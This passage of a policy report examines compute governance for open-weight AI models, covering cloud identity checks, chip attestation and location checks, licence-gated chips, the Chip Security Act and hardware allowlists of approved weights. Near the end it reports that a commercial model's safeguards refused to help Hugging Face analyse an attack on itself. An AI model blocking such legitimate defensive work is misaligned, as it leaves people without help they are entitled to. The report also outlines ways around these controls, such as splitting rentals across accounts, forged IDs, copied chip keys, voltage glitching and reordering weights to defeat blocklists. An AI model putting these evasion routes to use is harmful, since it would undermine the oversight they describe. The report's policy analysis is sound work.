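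The table compares the 20 chip-hour estimate with the proposed thresholds, assuming the same efficiency and a rent of $2.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Chip-hours | Rent | Times larger than the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on foreign training (Biden's order) | 10^26 operations | 69 million | $139 million | 3.3 million |
| Egan and Heim's KYC scheme | About 2 × 10^25 FLOP (GPT-4) | 14 million | $28 million | 670,000 |
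| First warning in that scheme | About 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $14 million | 330,000 |
| Notification under the EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $14 million | 330,000 |
| EU guideline on modifying a model, applied to V4 Pro | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.2 million | $4.3 million | 100,000 |
| Identity checks in the 2024 draft rule | None, for foreign customers | Any | Any | Always applies |

More ambitious projects would also fall below Egan and Heim's threshold of 14 million chip-hours. The 147,000 chip-hours used for DeepSeek's R1 are around a hundredth of it. Inference uses chip-hours even more slowly. Someone who continuously rented two H200s, enough for the 30 coding agents in Nodul's tests, would take almost 800 years to reach the threshold.

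Lowering the threshold to 20 chip-hours would cover anyone who rented one chip for a day. It would then be simpler to identify every customer, as the 2024 draft proposed for foreigners. The government could then find out who had rented a server, but not which customers had fine-tuned a model or why.

### Ways around the duty

Customers might try to stay below a threshold by splitting their computing among several cloud providers. Some bank customers do something similar with cash. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers began to split large sums into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Heim and colleagues think a frontier developer would find it difficult to split its computing this way. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer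 would have to divide the next model's training among more than ten large providers. Few companies have enough capacity to take on a share, and splitting the training would slow it down.

A medium-sized project is much easier to split across accounts. If the threshold were 10,000 chip-hours, a project the size of R1 would need 15 accounts to stay under it, and separate servers could share much of the reinforcement learning. Providers could look for customers they have in common using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals matching names without exposing the rest of each list. But this method would miss customers who used different names, and Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict the sharing of this information between competitors.

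Resellers add another layer between the provider and the user. The 2024 draft would have required foreign resellers to verify their customers, but the American provider would have had to rely on another company's checks. The draft also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. Customers could also use forged documents, and Heim and colleagues note that websites already claim to use AI to generate convincing photographs of fake identity cards.

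A customer can also avoid checks by renting in a country that doesn't require them. This is hard for someone who needs tens of thousands of chips, because a few American companies own most of the world's supply, but someone who needs eight can use almost any provider. A person who owns a suitable server isn't subject to the checks, since no cloud provider is involved.

Reports under a KYC duty help the government that receives them supervise its own companies and their customers. But if that government is breaking an agreement with other states, it can tell its cloud companies to leave its project out of their records. Providers can also alter billing data, which customers can hardly do, and many frontier developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do. The other parties to the agreement would need to audit the records and compare them with the meters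 and chips on site.

Only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include know-your-customer (KYC) checks for compute providers. Only MIRI's draft treaty would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

### Objections about cost and privacy

US financial companies spent an estimated $40.7 billion to prevent financial crime in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. Several companies that commented on the planned American rule expected substantial costs, and some feared that foreign customers would move to providers elsewhere. Others argued that skilled hackers would evade the checks. The Commerce Department responded by letting each provider design its own procedures, dropping the idea of collecting national identification numbers, and offering exemptions to providers with good security practices.

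Egan and Heim answer that their scheme would affect only a handful of customers at a few large, well-resourced companies. This is persuasive for a threshold at the level of GPT-4. It is much less persuasive for a threshold low enough to include small fine-tuning jobs, because the scheme would then apply to universities, start-ups and hobbyists.

Privacy raises a similar trade-off. A provider that counts chip-hours learns nothing about a customer's data. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers should contact the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Astral Codex Ten adds that banks already run identity checks and monitor even trivial purchases, so KYC rules for chips would change little. That is a good reply to objections about sharing a customer's name and payment details, but it doesn't justify inspecting the customer's code or weights, which a provider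 would need to do to recognise a forbidden model.

International reporting is more sensitive. Heim and colleagues point out that Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and that the US government used its surveillance powers in 2022 to demand access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. They suggest that providers could report a foreign customer to that customer's own government, which would exchange some information with the US government. This might work between allies, but a government that suspected a rival of cheating would have little reason to trust the rival's reports.

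### What the duty catches

KYC works best against customers who need a lot of rented compute for a long time. It would make it hard for a blacklisted company to rent a frontier-scale cluster under its own name, and shell companies would face closer scrutiny. KYC could also reveal a large deployment of an open model. Running 100,000 agents would take almost 7,000 H200s, which would use 14 million chip-hours in less than three months. The provider would meter those hours whether the chips were training or running a model, so it would notice the customer even if it couldn't identify the weights.

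Identifying smaller customers helps mainly after something has gone wrong. If investigators trace a cyberattack to a rented server, the provider's records may lead them to the person who paid for it, and the provider can close the account immediately. Investigators have much less to follow if the customer only fine-tunes a model on the server, because the customer can download the adapter, delete the files and use the fine-tuned model elsewhere.

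Identity checks with no minimum would still make anonymous work on the largest open models more expensive. Someone who wanted to stay anonymous might have to buy a server with eight H200s, which probably costs more than $200,000, instead of renting one for at most a few hundred dollars. That could deter an individual or a small criminal group, unless a smaller model that runs on a gaming card was good enough.

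## Chips that report what they run

Cloud companies can identify a customer, but they usually can't see which model the customer has loaded. The chips could supply that information. Many processors can produce a signed statement of the software they loaded at startup, which someone can check without visiting the site. This is called remote attestation. Google uses it to check the chips in its own data centres, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), and some video games rely on a related security chip to stop cheating.

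Attestation works as well on a single server as on a cluster of 100,000 chips, because each chip produces its own report. Most other verification methods get weaker as the number of chips falls. However, many chips don't support attestation, and owners can interfere with it.

### How remote attestation works

Details vary between makers, but the process usually has five steps.

1. In the factory, the maker stores a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Only the secret key can produce the chip's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it.
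2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can alter computes a hash of the next piece of firmware and records it before running that piece. Each piece then does the same for the one after it.
3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number.
4. The chip puts this number and the recorded hashes into a report and signs it with the secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature, then checks that the maker issued the chip's certificate and has not withdrawn it. Finally, it compares the hashes with those of firmware it already trusts.

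The random number stops an owner from replaying a report that the chip signed before someone changed its software. Many security chips keep the hashes from the second step as one running value,

new value = H(old value, hash of the next piece),

where H is the hash function. If anyone changes, skips or reorders a piece, the final value comes out different.

Recording firmware in this way doesn't stop bad firmware from running. A separate feature, secure boot, makes the chip refuse any firmware that its maker has not signed. A chip with both features can run only the maker's firmware and can also prove which version it has.

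### What the signed report covers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant current example because its security features are on the AI chip itself. The H100 has keys fused into it during manufacture, accepts only signed firmware, and sends its attestation reports to a trusted execution environment, an area of the server's main processor designed to protect data and code even from whoever controls the rest of the machine.

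Nvidia built these features so that cloud customers could process confidential data on rented chips. The report therefore identifies the chip and shows that its firmware and settings are sound. It doesn't cover the customer's program or the weights in the chip's memory.

Software can extend the chain to the model's weights. The main processor can hash the customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that holds the customer's software) when the virtual machine starts. If it contains a program that hashes every weights file before loading it, the verifier can learn which model the chips are running, and could in principle allow only models on a list. The program would also have to hash any adapters and prevent users from running their own code, which might load other weights without recording them. The verifier would have to examine all this software in advance, which would replace part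 of the work of checking hardware.

Large open models also need several chips at once. Ansari reports that Nvidia's protected mode did not yet support multi-chip jobs, though the company planned to add that support. Nvidia now advertises it for Blackwell, the generation after the H100. Without it, attestation would not fully cover even two chips running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

An owner can also stop the reports by leaving the feature off or disconnecting the chip. A missing report doesn't prove cheating, because chips also break. At the failure rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3.1, a stock of 10 million chips would have about 4,800 faults a day. Eight more chips that stopped reporting would be hard to notice unless inspectors collected the broken ones.

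### Checking where a chip is

A signed answer can also help to locate a chip. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2,

which is 150 km for each millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China. An owner can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive sooner.

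Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Brass and Aarne, whose analysis Ansari cites, estimate that a worldwide network would need several dozen landmark servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

The result is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. If someone copied the key to a device in Malaysia, that device could answer for the chip while the chip was somewhere else. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports compulsory checks, accepts that software versions are easier to fool than purpose-built hardware. It argues that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would still have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is a good argument for large data centres, but someone hiding one server would have to fake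 the location of only eight chips.

Location checks could help inspectors find hidden chips if the chips still respond. The checks don't show what the chips are running, since a chip in an approved building can run any model its owner has downloaded.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Several designs would make owners cooperate by stopping a chip from working unless it regularly receives permission. CNAS proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was valid and current. Where the rules required an operating licence, the module would also block any chip without one. The licence is a signed permission from the manufacturer or a regulator that expires unless renewed. A regulator could refuse renewal to an owner who had obtained the chip illegally or who wouldn't take part in a required check.

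CNAS would introduce this in stages. Firmware updates could add a basic licence to exported chips fairly soon. Later chips would be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves permanent traces an inspector can find. Eventually, chips would be tamper-proof. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the hardware security.

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) puts more of the checking beside the chip. *Part II* of a study for the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes its two main components. A Guarantee Processor checks the AI chip's activity against agreed rules, and a Secure Enclosure protects both the chip and the processor from tampering. Developers could then prove that they had followed a rule without showing anyone their code. The rules could be updated later, but only with the approval of parties named in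 advance.

The strongest version puts the Guarantee Processor in the path of the data entering and leaving the AI chip, perhaps by replacing the server's network card, so that it doesn't have to rely on what the AI chip reports about its own work. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking past work. It isn't sufficient for a promise about future work, because an owner could openly break the enclosure and keep using the chip, so they want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently when someone tries to open it.

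James Petrie's 2025 off-switch design, which Ansari describes, would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some logic the chip can't work without. Every block holds a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. To refill it, the block issues a random number and waits for a licence signed with the right key. If the allowance reaches zero, the block halts its piece of logic and the chip starts to produce faults. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks to run one chip without a licence. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

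Kulp and colleagues proposed a milder penalty, in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its computing performance. This would ruin a frontier training run but matter much less to someone with an open model. The fine-tuning run that took eight H100s two and a half hours would take about ten days if they were throttled. If the limit applied only to arithmetic and not memory speed, eight throttled chips with enough memory could still run DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 330 tokens a second in total, assuming 40% efficiency.

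Usage allowances have the same weakness. The fine-tuning job takes less than one H100-day, so any allowance that let a business use its chip for a normal day would also cover the job. To catch small violations, a licence would have to depend on which software and weights the chip had loaded.

### How far the designs are from working

The chip mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Ansari complains that most writing on chip controls comes from policy researchers who don't ask whether the controls can be built, and rates 20 mechanisms for feasibility. Attestation based on existing commercial features is "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. FlexHEG, built-in off-switches and attestation that could withstand a hostile state still need research and development. A scheme in which several governments must jointly approve a training run is "speculative".

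Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for an off-switch block, because payment cards and similar devices need a lot of extra circuitry to resist attacks. FlexHEG can concentrate its defences in one place, but that creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through a second processor. A cheaper option is to reuse the performance counters already on the H100, which track FLOP and memory use. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined cheat, because the counters exist for debugging and firmware can access them.

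Ansari quotes FlexHEG's designers, Petrie and colleagues, as being confident that some version of it is feasible, though they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. The disagreement is more about timing than about whether the idea can work. Governments can impose these features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this period may end before the designs are ready.

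Another gap, which matters more for open models, is that most of the mechanisms are meant for training. Ansari finds no comprehensive plan for governing the compute used in inference.

### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have focused on where chips are. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to stop smugglers from diverting exported AI chips to China. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, co-sponsored the matching House bill. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, he had first planned to also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

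Reports differ on what the bill would require. A congressional committee's press release, reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, describes location verification as mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the bill does not force companies to install location-tracking technology or a remote shut-off. A 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee helps explain the difference. It lets exporters choose among several "chip security mechanisms", including periodic audits at the customer's site, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and electronic location checks, so an exporter could comply without changing the chip.

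The bill also does not require the stronger designs. In *The Chip Security Act*, CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the bill requires a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group was replying to Nvidia, whose public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argues that a deliberate off-switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit.

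The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that when Nvidia's representatives were asked in private whether the company could do it, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. He adds that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

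Support for the Chip Security Act grew in November 2026 because of a scandal over Nvidia's links with Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. US prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed over alleged smuggling to China, and the company says it obeys export law. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Industry executives warned that compulsory tracking would discourage exports, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, and trade groups said Chinese competitors would gain. Congress had not passed the Act by 3 December, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of tighter controls who saw up to a 65% chance that at least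 a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia introduced the software in 2025 to let customers monitor their chips, but it can also verify a chip's identity and location. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, or about 0.5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch AI's tally. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not said how it would punish a company that refused.

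Neither the bill nor Nvidia's software would let anyone disable a chip found in the wrong country. Foster intends to propose a way to do that next. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that his bill for 2027 would require a licence to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. This resembles the CNAS design, but as reported it doesn't cover which model a licensed chip runs.

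China has already objected to the idea of controls inside imported chips. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

### Old chips and other makers' chips

New hardware features don't change chips already in use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG hardware to all leading chip designs. It would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to make the old ones useless for frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

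That estimate suits an agreement about frontier training, where old chips stop mattering once they are too slow to compete. Old chips remain useful for open models much longer. A server with A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, can run the 4-bit version of Mistral Large 3, and each new compact model adds to what such machines can do.

Petrie and Aarne propose retrofitting servers to shorten the delay. Engineers could replace a server's network card with a FlexHEG version, or plug a Guarantee Processor into a spare slot and let it read the AI chip's memory. But a retrofitted component is easier to detach, and Nvidia's protected mode currently blocks other devices from reading the memory. A firmware update is faster still and could make some existing chips require a licence. But a cheating owner has a strong incentive not to install it, and an owner whose chips are unrecorded may never receive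 it.

Attestation also requires trust in the manufacturer. The last step relies on the manufacturer's certificates, so a manufacturer that kept copies of its chips' keys could sign any report. This risk may be acceptable between companies, but in an agreement between the United States and China, the manufacturers would come from the countries being verified. China would have to trust certificates from Nvidia, which the American government might be able to compel, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Ansari regards a backdoor introduced during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states, because one alteration can affect an entire production run.

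FlexHEG's designers want its components to be open source so that each side can look for backdoors. Experts could then check the design, but they would still need evidence that the factory had followed it. Each government could instead attach its own device and accept a result only when the devices agreed, as in Cankaya's scheme for replaying responses. Every server covered by the agreement would then need space and connections for several devices.

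### Owners who attack their own chips

A company renting out chips normally wants the chips' security to work, but a government hiding a violation wants to defeat that security and has the chips in its own laboratory. Researchers have already defeated current confidential-computing hardware with physical attacks. Ansari notes that makers generally don't intend these products to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

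Ansari argues that chips can be useful for verification even if they can be broken. Commercial firms will mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which known techniques can address. Well-funded criminals might attack some chips physically, so breaking them has to cost more than complying. States have the laboratories to defeat almost any protection, but only one chip at a time, and doing this to thousands is economically implausible even for them. Their attacks must also leave traces for inspectors.

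This reasoning is persuasive for frontier training but mostly fails for open models, because a laboratory would have to tamper with only two to sixteen chips. Inspectors would also struggle to find so few. Suppose a state has tampered with k of its 10 million chips, and examining a chip always reveals tampering. For a 90% chance of finding at least one of the k chips, inspectors must examine a fraction of about 1 − 0.1^(1/k) of the 10 million.

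| Altered chips | Share to examine | Chips to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 6.8 million |
| 8 | 25% | 2.5 million |
| 16 | 13% | 1.3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 23,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.023% | 2,300 |

Inspectors could improve their chances of finding altered chips by starting with those that had stopped reporting or sent unusual reports. But this would not help them find an altered chip that sent convincing reports. An enclosure that destroys the chip when opened would make each attempt to alter one more expensive, though a state that needed eight working chips could afford to ruin many more than that.

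### Who holds the keys

An operating licence gives its issuer power over other people's computers. If chips stop when their licences expire, whoever signs the licences can shut down a company, or a country's hospitals and banks, by refusing to renew them. Attackers could also release chips from the issuer's control by stealing the signing key, or disable them by blocking renewals.

For this reason, Ansari expects the strongest objections to chip controls to be political. The United States would currently hold most of the power, which countries that import chips would be unwilling to accept. Nuclear inspections differ because the International Atomic Energy Agency can't switch off a reactor remotely. Domestically, a government could use a chip registry to suppress critics, and large AI companies could press for licence rules that exclude academic and open-source rivals.

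The usual remedy is to divide the power, and Petrie and colleagues suggest that approval could require all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. But requiring all of them would let any one government stop everyone's chips by refusing, and requiring only a majority would let a coalition shut down a rival. Chips could instead keep working until several governments agree to disable them. This protects owners better, but a cheating owner could disconnect the chips so that they never receive the order. Ansari finds no detailed design for sharing this authority.

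The length of a licence involves a similar compromise. A year-long licence would leave time to settle disputes before anyone's chips stopped, but a small team needs only hours to fine-tune an open model. If licences were short enough to interrupt that work, every data centre would need a new signature from abroad almost every day.

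## Chips that run only approved models

Limits on chip-hours or FLOP let small fine-tuning jobs through. A chip might catch them if it checked which weights it was loading and rejected any not on an allowlist of approved weights. This check would work as well on eight chips as on 80,000, as long as each chip had the feature and its owner hadn't disabled it.

### How the check would work

A complete system would need five steps.

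1. A developer submits a model to an approval body, which tests it.
2. If the model passes, the body computes a fingerprint (a hash) of the weights and signs it with a secret key.
3. Chips receive the signed list over the internet or from a storage device.
4. When a user loads a model, the chip hashes the weights and looks for the result on the list.
5. If the hash is there, the model runs. Otherwise the chip refuses to run it, or runs it and records the hash for an inspector.

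Large models complicate the fourth step because no single chip holds the whole file. The usual solution in computer security is to cut the file into blocks, hash each block, and then hash the hashes in pairs until only one remains. The approval body signs that last hash, and a chip can check any block using the few hashes that connect it to the signed one. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 1.56 TB file would split into about 1.6 million 1 MB blocks, and checking one would take 21 connecting hashes. One processor core hashing 2 GB a second would take 13 minutes to hash the whole file, but many cores could share the work.

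The weights also have to stay the same after the check, or a program could load an approved model and then overwrite it. Firmware could prevent this by locking the memory that holds the weights. The lock would also prevent full fine-tuning, which overwrites the weights, so chips used for training would need separate permission.

### Keeping the check out of the owner's reach

The 2026 online essay *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* proposes a check of this kind for graphics processing units (GPUs), which include Nvidia's AI chips. Its author compares approval to the certificates websites use to show that they encrypt visitors' data. The check would go into CUDA, Nvidia's closed-source software for running programs on its chips. New chips tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so their owners couldn't avoid the check by keeping an old version. Owners of older chips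 could, though the author expects those chips to run large new models less efficiently.

This plan is vulnerable because CUDA runs on a computer the owner controls. Phone apps already have the same problem, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI systems on mobile devices. In one defence it describes, the app verifies a model's hash at start-up, but the verification code is on the user's phone, where the user can reverse engineer or alter it.

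Firmware is harder to replace, because secure boot rejects any version that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Petrie and Aarne describe a second feature, rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling an old version that lacks the check. Neither feature is completely secure against physical attack. An attacker can sometimes make the chip accept unsigned firmware by disturbing its voltage at the moment it verifies the signature.

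One reader of the 2026 essay wanted the check built into the hardware, as Apple does to keep unsigned software off its devices, and warned that Nvidia's attestation has probably had much less testing than Apple's system. The essay's author has built a proof of concept. Because CUDA's code is secret, it uses a security feature of AMD's server processors, so it doesn't show that the check would work inside an Nvidia GPU.

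### One changed weight makes a new fingerprint

Suppose the approval body has signed the hash of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and an engineer at a hospital downloads the model and changes one of its 1.6 trillion weights from 0.50 to 0.51. The model's answers will almost certainly stay the same, but its hash will be completely different. The chip won't run the hospital's file, just as it wouldn't run a version trained to write malware, because comparing hashes shows only whether two files differ, not how much or whether the difference matters.

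Ordinary use produces new files all the time. Quantising the model to 8 bits makes a new file, quantising it to 4 bits makes another, and two programs that round differently make different 4-bit files. If the hospital fine-tuned its model every week and kept it at three precisions, it would need 156 approvals a year.

The 2026 essay accepts that no test can reliably show that a model is safe, so it suggests treating the developer's original as safe and refusing to run any modified version. This assumes that developers publish their models with reasonable safeguards. The author concedes that the rule would also stop harmless research, and suggests applying it only to powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level at which Anthropic requires stricter safeguards.

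A chip can't determine from an unfamiliar file how capable the model is, but it can measure how much memory the file takes up. The rule could therefore exempt models of 32 GB or less, which are small enough for a gaming card. But someone could then divide K3.1 Pro among 49 chips, each holding no more than 32 GB. To prevent this, the chips would have to track which other chips they were working with.

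Adapters cause a different problem because they leave the original weights unchanged. A program can run the adapter separately and add its output to that of the approved weights, whose hash still matches one on the list. To detect this, the firmware would have to recognise the adapter as part of the model.

The approval body could allow fine-tuning by approving adapters separately. The hospital would keep the approved V4 Pro and submit only its adapter, and the body would test the two together. It would still test every release first, but each update would have to wait for its test, and a company that changes all of a model's weights couldn't use the scheme. Adapters can also be combined, and a hundred approved adapters make 4,950 pairs that the body hasn't tested, so the chip would have to allow only one adapter at a time.

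The body could instead approve the hospital itself. It would examine the hospital's staff and procedures, then give the hospital a key for signing its own versions, and could withdraw the key later. This removes the delay, but the body would no longer test each version before it ran, so a harmful one would run until somebody noticed it. A thief or dishonest employee with the key could approve any model. The arrangement is weakest in an international agreement, where a government could give keys to the laboratory it was using to cheat.

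The rules could also allow small changes. A trusted computer would compare the new weights with the approved ones and accept them if no weight had moved by more than a set amount. This would automatically accept most quantised copies, since rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. But a small change in the weights can cause a large change in behaviour. Schulman and colleagues found that even the smallest adapters can sometimes match full fine-tuning. A limit loose enough for 4-bit rounding could easily accept a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

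Within one country, approving the fine-tuner is probably the most workable of these options, because courts and regulators can punish a company that abuses its key. Rival governments would have more reason to insist on testing every adapter, but they would have to accept the delays.

### Telling a model from other arithmetic

An allowlist also works only if the chip can detect that it has been given a model. AI chips are general-purpose and run any program on any numbers supplied with it. Language models mostly multiply matrices, as do many scientific simulations, so a user could load a model's weights as if they were weather measurements. To prevent this, the chip could block every unsigned program or try to recognise models by how they behave.

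*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a working version of the strict approach, built on a small chip with reconfigurable circuits. The chip's processor normally starts each matrix multiplication by writing a list of settings, such as where the weights are in memory and how large the matrices are. In WADJET, a separate authority encrypts and signs the whole list, and a hardware gate decrypts it, checks it and passes it on. Each list works only once. While the chip ran a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved lists and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated. It delayed each multiplication by about ten microseconds, or 2 milliseconds for the 210 multiplications in one pass through the model.

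The gate checks addresses and sizes but not the weights stored at those addresses. A fine-tuned model's matrices are usually exactly the same size as the original's, so someone could copy them into the same place in memory and every approved job would still run. El-Hadedy leaves the protection of stored data to other systems. An allowlist would need both the gate and the hash check.

Signing every program is practical for a small device with a fixed task, but less practical in a research laboratory, where programmers may change their code many times a day. The authority would also have to reject general tools, which make up much of AI software, because an approved program that multiplies any matrices the user supplies can run any model.

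If a chip could detect when it was running an AI model, it could let other work run without a signature. One possible sign of AI work is a high proportion of multiply-accumulate operations, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Ansari finds that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against users who disguise their work. Power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulations, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

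Mistakes would disrupt a lot of legitimate work if chips blocked anything that looked like an unapproved model. If 10 million chips each ran one legitimate job a day, a 5% false positive rate would block 500,000 jobs a day.

A chip could slow suspicious programs down instead of blocking them, so a program flagged by mistake would finish late rather than not at all. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues for continuous controls like this and criticises most existing proposals for offering only on/off controls. But a small fine-tuning job would still finish in about a day on chips slowed tenfold.

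Detecting particular forbidden models is no easier. A blocklist of their hashes would fail as soon as someone changed one weight. A system might instead search for long runs of weights from those models, but someone could evade it by reordering the units inside many layers, which doesn't affect the model's answers. A short program could produce as many reordered copies as needed.

### Locking the weights instead of the chip

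Developers who want to keep control of their weights can instead restrict which chips may run their models. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed this as an unsolved research question. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for it called the Weight Custody Manifest.

Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a standard under which the developer encrypts the weights and signs a list of conditions that the customer's hardware and software must meet. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says the standard "protects the model from the customer". When the customer starts the model, the customer's program requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The server's processor then returns a signed report of what is running, as does the GPU if the conditions require it. If the reports are valid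 and recent and match the conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can open. The developer can withdraw access later.

OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs in one ordinary program with made-up evidence. The public version's 91 tests check the protocol's logic but not the GPU's cryptography. The broker also can't distinguish a signature from the genuine chip from one made by someone who has extracted the chip's key.

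Nobody needs the broker's key to run a model whose weights are already public. Moonshot could encrypt a new copy of K3.1 Pro, but anyone with the November files could still run them. The standard also doesn't stop the hardware from running other models, so a server that met all of a developer's conditions could later run a stripped copy of V4 Pro. A company that fine-tunes an open model can use the standard to protect its own version, but the original stays public.

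Governments could require a similar safeguard for models that are still secret. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes "model locking", in which chips encrypt the weights during training and only approved chips can decrypt them. Model locking would not prevent misuse by the developer's own staff. Scher and Thiergart suggest that keeping weights in a few secure places may be the only chance to monitor inference, because a verifier would otherwise have to monitor every running copy. They add that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to develop.

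### Who would sign the list

A body that approves AI models would have to judge whether each one was dangerous. Website certificates are a poor guide to who should do this, because a certificate authority checks a simple technical fact, such as who controls a web address, and a fraudulent shop can get a certificate as easily as an honest one. The 2026 essay leaves open who should approve models.

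The choice would affect international trade as well as safety. The essay notes that most of the strongest open models come from China. In July 2026, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. If an American agency signed the list for Nvidia's chips, China could reasonably suspect that a refusal to approve a Chinese model was meant to protect American companies. China could also keep running its models on Huawei's chips.

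*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that several major states approve any rule that chips enforce. As with operating licences, requiring every state's signature would give each state a veto, in this case over a rival's models. If one signature were enough, developers would go to the most lenient state.

To guard against theft of signing keys, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key, and giving different batches of chips different keys so that one stolen key would not unlock them all. An allowlist needs the same precautions, since a thief with the key could approve any model.

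Some of these arguments go back to a 2023 proposal, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, under which AI chips would stop working without a regular signal from a regulator. A critic raised the same worry about remote shutdowns and added that many sensitive computers have no internet connection. The critic also compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. Few people wanted the chip, which would have let the authorities decode messages.

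The replies were that staff could carry a signed licence file to a disconnected computer, and that consumers would never encounter the rules. An allowlist can also travel as a file, but a disconnected chip might not receive notice that the approval body has withdrawn a model. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and blocking chips that miss one, so a withdrawn model could keep running for about three months. The second reply holds only if the rules are limited to large installations. The 2023 proposal would probably not audit a company with 16 H100s, which are enough to run V4 Pro at 4 bits.

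### The case for open models

In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter with 25 signatories that opposes "premature restrictions" on open models. The letter argues that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI without training their own, increase competition, and let customers keep control of their data. It adds that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine.

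When Hugging Face was attacked that month, it first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards couldn't recognise that the company was defending itself, according to Formosa Deportiva. Hugging Face then contained the attack with GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An allowlist that included GLM 5.2 would have permitted this, but if Hugging Face had needed to fine-tune the model that day, it would have had to wait for the new version to be approved.

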